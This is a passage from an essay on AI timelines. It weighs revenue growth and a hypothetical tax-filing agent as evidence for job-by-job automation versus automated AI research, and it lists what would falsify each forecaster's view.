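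Revenue is a rougher measure of how far AI has spread. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate so far in 2026. Revenue doesn't distinguish complete jobs from help with parts of them, but its growth shows that customers are finding more uses worth paying for. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached $100 billion a year in July, about 0.1% of world output. Three more years of eightfold growth would take it to about $50 trillion, close to half of world output today. Either this growth slows sharply within a few years, or the job-by-job route to transformative AI is itself very fast.

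Revenue can also grow for a long time without full automation. Cotra observes that removing all the people from any major sector would still cut its output by 100%, however many machines it has. The tax job also can't be finished without a person as long as the owner has to supply passwords, explain odd purchases and sign. An agent that does 38 of the 40 hours is very valuable, but the owner remains a bottleneck. An economy made of such jobs would grow much faster even if none of them were fully automated.

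### What would count against each view

Kokotajlo thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, but he allows for 2028 or 2029, so an uneventful 2027 would be only mild evidence against him. Stronger evidence would be researchers at Anthropic reporting growing speed-ups while the company's capabilities index returned to its old rate of growth. That would mean limited computing power or harder problems were cancelling out the extra labour. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down.

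Patel's forecast could also fail after AI takes over AI research. AI might then make rapid progress on every task that can be scored, while his video editor and general manager keep their jobs. If that lasted more than a year or two, he would have been wrong that narrow progress in research quickly becomes general.

The strongest evidence against Erdil's view would be progress that kept speeding up while computing power and real data stayed roughly constant. A single doubling at one company is not enough to show this, especially if Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments. Several more doublings would be hard to reconcile with his estimate of 10 to 20%. His forecasts for 2027 can be tested sooner. If agents still struggled with unfamiliar video games then, it would suggest that even he had been too optimistic about the near term.

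A reliable tax agent in 2028 would fit either route. The time-horizon calculation gives that date for many plausible inputs without assuming an explosion in research, and the AI Futures Project would also expect such an agent. The other skills that improved at the same time would be better evidence of which route was right. If agents became good at bookkeeping after companies had built thousands of accounting environments, but remained poor at jobs without such environments, that would favour the job-by-job route. If they became good at bookkeeping, video editing and wedding planning within the same few months, with little practice at any of them, that would be strong evidence for the research route.
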